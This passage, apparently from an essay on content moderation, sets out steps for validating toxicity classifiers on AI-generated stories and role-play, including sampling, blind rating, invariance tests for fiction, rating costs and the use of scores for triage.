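2. Write the rubric with people who could get hurt, such as members of the groups that stories depict and former users of companion apps. Hartmann and colleagues ask for their disagreements to stay on record. The worked examples should include difficult cases.

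3. Sample outputs without regard to their scores, because a study of flagged text alone can't measure recall. If 2 percent of outputs are harmful and recall is around 40 percent, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 harmful cases, and therefore about 4,600 outputs.

4. Have several people rate each output with its full context and without seeing the toxicity score. Keep the individual ratings as well as the majority verdict.

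5. Fix the threshold in advance, then report precision, recall and the base rate together. Compare the classifier with random flagging and with a simple list of swear words.

6. Check what else drives the score. If length, genre or profanity predicts it better than the harm ratings do, the score is mostly measuring something else.

7. Follow some users over time, with their consent, to see whether the rubric's verdicts predict distress or other outcomes. Otherwise the study shows only that a classifier agrees or disagrees with raters' guesses.

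8. Test invariance, which requires equally harmful fiction and non-fiction to have the same chance of a flag. Researchers can fit

 log-odds of a flag = a + b × harm + c × fiction + d × (harm × fiction),

 where "fiction" is 1 for stories and 0 for other text. A positive c with d near zero would mean that the classifier flags stories too readily at every level of harm. A negative d would mean that its flags follow harm less closely in stories. Minimal pairs can then help show whether the fictional frame itself is responsible.

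9. Publish the version of everything, and repeat the study for each language and after each update.

Rating only a sample of the unflagged outputs at the third step can make the recall estimate unreliable. In the invented test, a team might rate all 300 flagged outputs but only 70 of the 700 others, and count each harmful output among the 70 as ten. If the sample contained no harmful outputs, estimated recall would be 100 percent. With one it would be 44 percent, and with two 29 percent.

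In the eighth step, raters may give a story a lower harm rating than an equally harmful message, because people tend to forgive imagined wrongs more readily than real ones. The classifier would then seem more biased against fiction than it is. Outcomes from the seventh step are the best protection against this error, but they will be the scarcest data in the study.

### Values, costs and triage

Harm is harder to observe than rudeness, as defenders of toxicity scores can fairly point out. The raters in *DisaBench* agreed far less about severity than about subject, and nobody can observe how a harmful chapter affects a reader's later life. For someone who has to decide about harm, a rough estimate of it is still more useful than a precise estimate of rudeness, unless the rough estimate is pure noise. When raters agree no better than chance, as they did about substance abuse in the Wattpad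 stories, their labels are noise, and no one should use them to train or test a classifier.

Rubrics also depend on value judgments. Their writers have to decide that lasting distress is a 2, or that a remote chance of death outweighs an artist's freedom. Toxicity scores depend on such judgments too, in the instructions to raters and the choice of threshold, but a rubric makes them easier to find and dispute. The judgments can still be biased. A company writing a rubric for its own product may rate embarrassment to the company as severe and a lonely user's dependence as mild, and careful raters would apply that rubric faithfully.

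Having people rate short texts costs less than it might seem. Wiegmann and colleagues' raters took an average of 33 seconds per five-sentence passage, so three ratings each for 4,600 passages would take about 127 hours. Whole conversations would take many times longer, specialists charge more than students, and reading distressing material for weeks is hard on the raters. But most of the expense is in validation, which a developer needs for only a sample of messages.

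The remaining use is triage, where an automated score helps decide what people should read first. Its value for triage depends on how much more often reviewers find what they are looking for in flagged text than in a random sample, which is precision divided by the base rate. In the Reddit posts about otome games, 4.5 percent of posts were toxic and a quarter of Perspective's flags were correct, so reviewers who started with the flags would have found toxic posts more than five times as fast as by reading at random. In the invented role-play test, precision is 2.7 percent and the base rate is 2 percent, a ratio of about 1.3. Reviewers who read 300 flagged outputs would find two more harmful ones than they would expect in a random 300.

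A toxicity score may be useful for triage where abuse is the main danger, such as on a forum or in a role-play app whose characters become abusive toward users. It would be a poor first filter for harmful instructions or manipulation, because much of the worst material would score low and be reviewed last. An operator who uses one anyway should have reviewers also read a random sample of low-scoring conversations, since they would otherwise not find out what the score misses.
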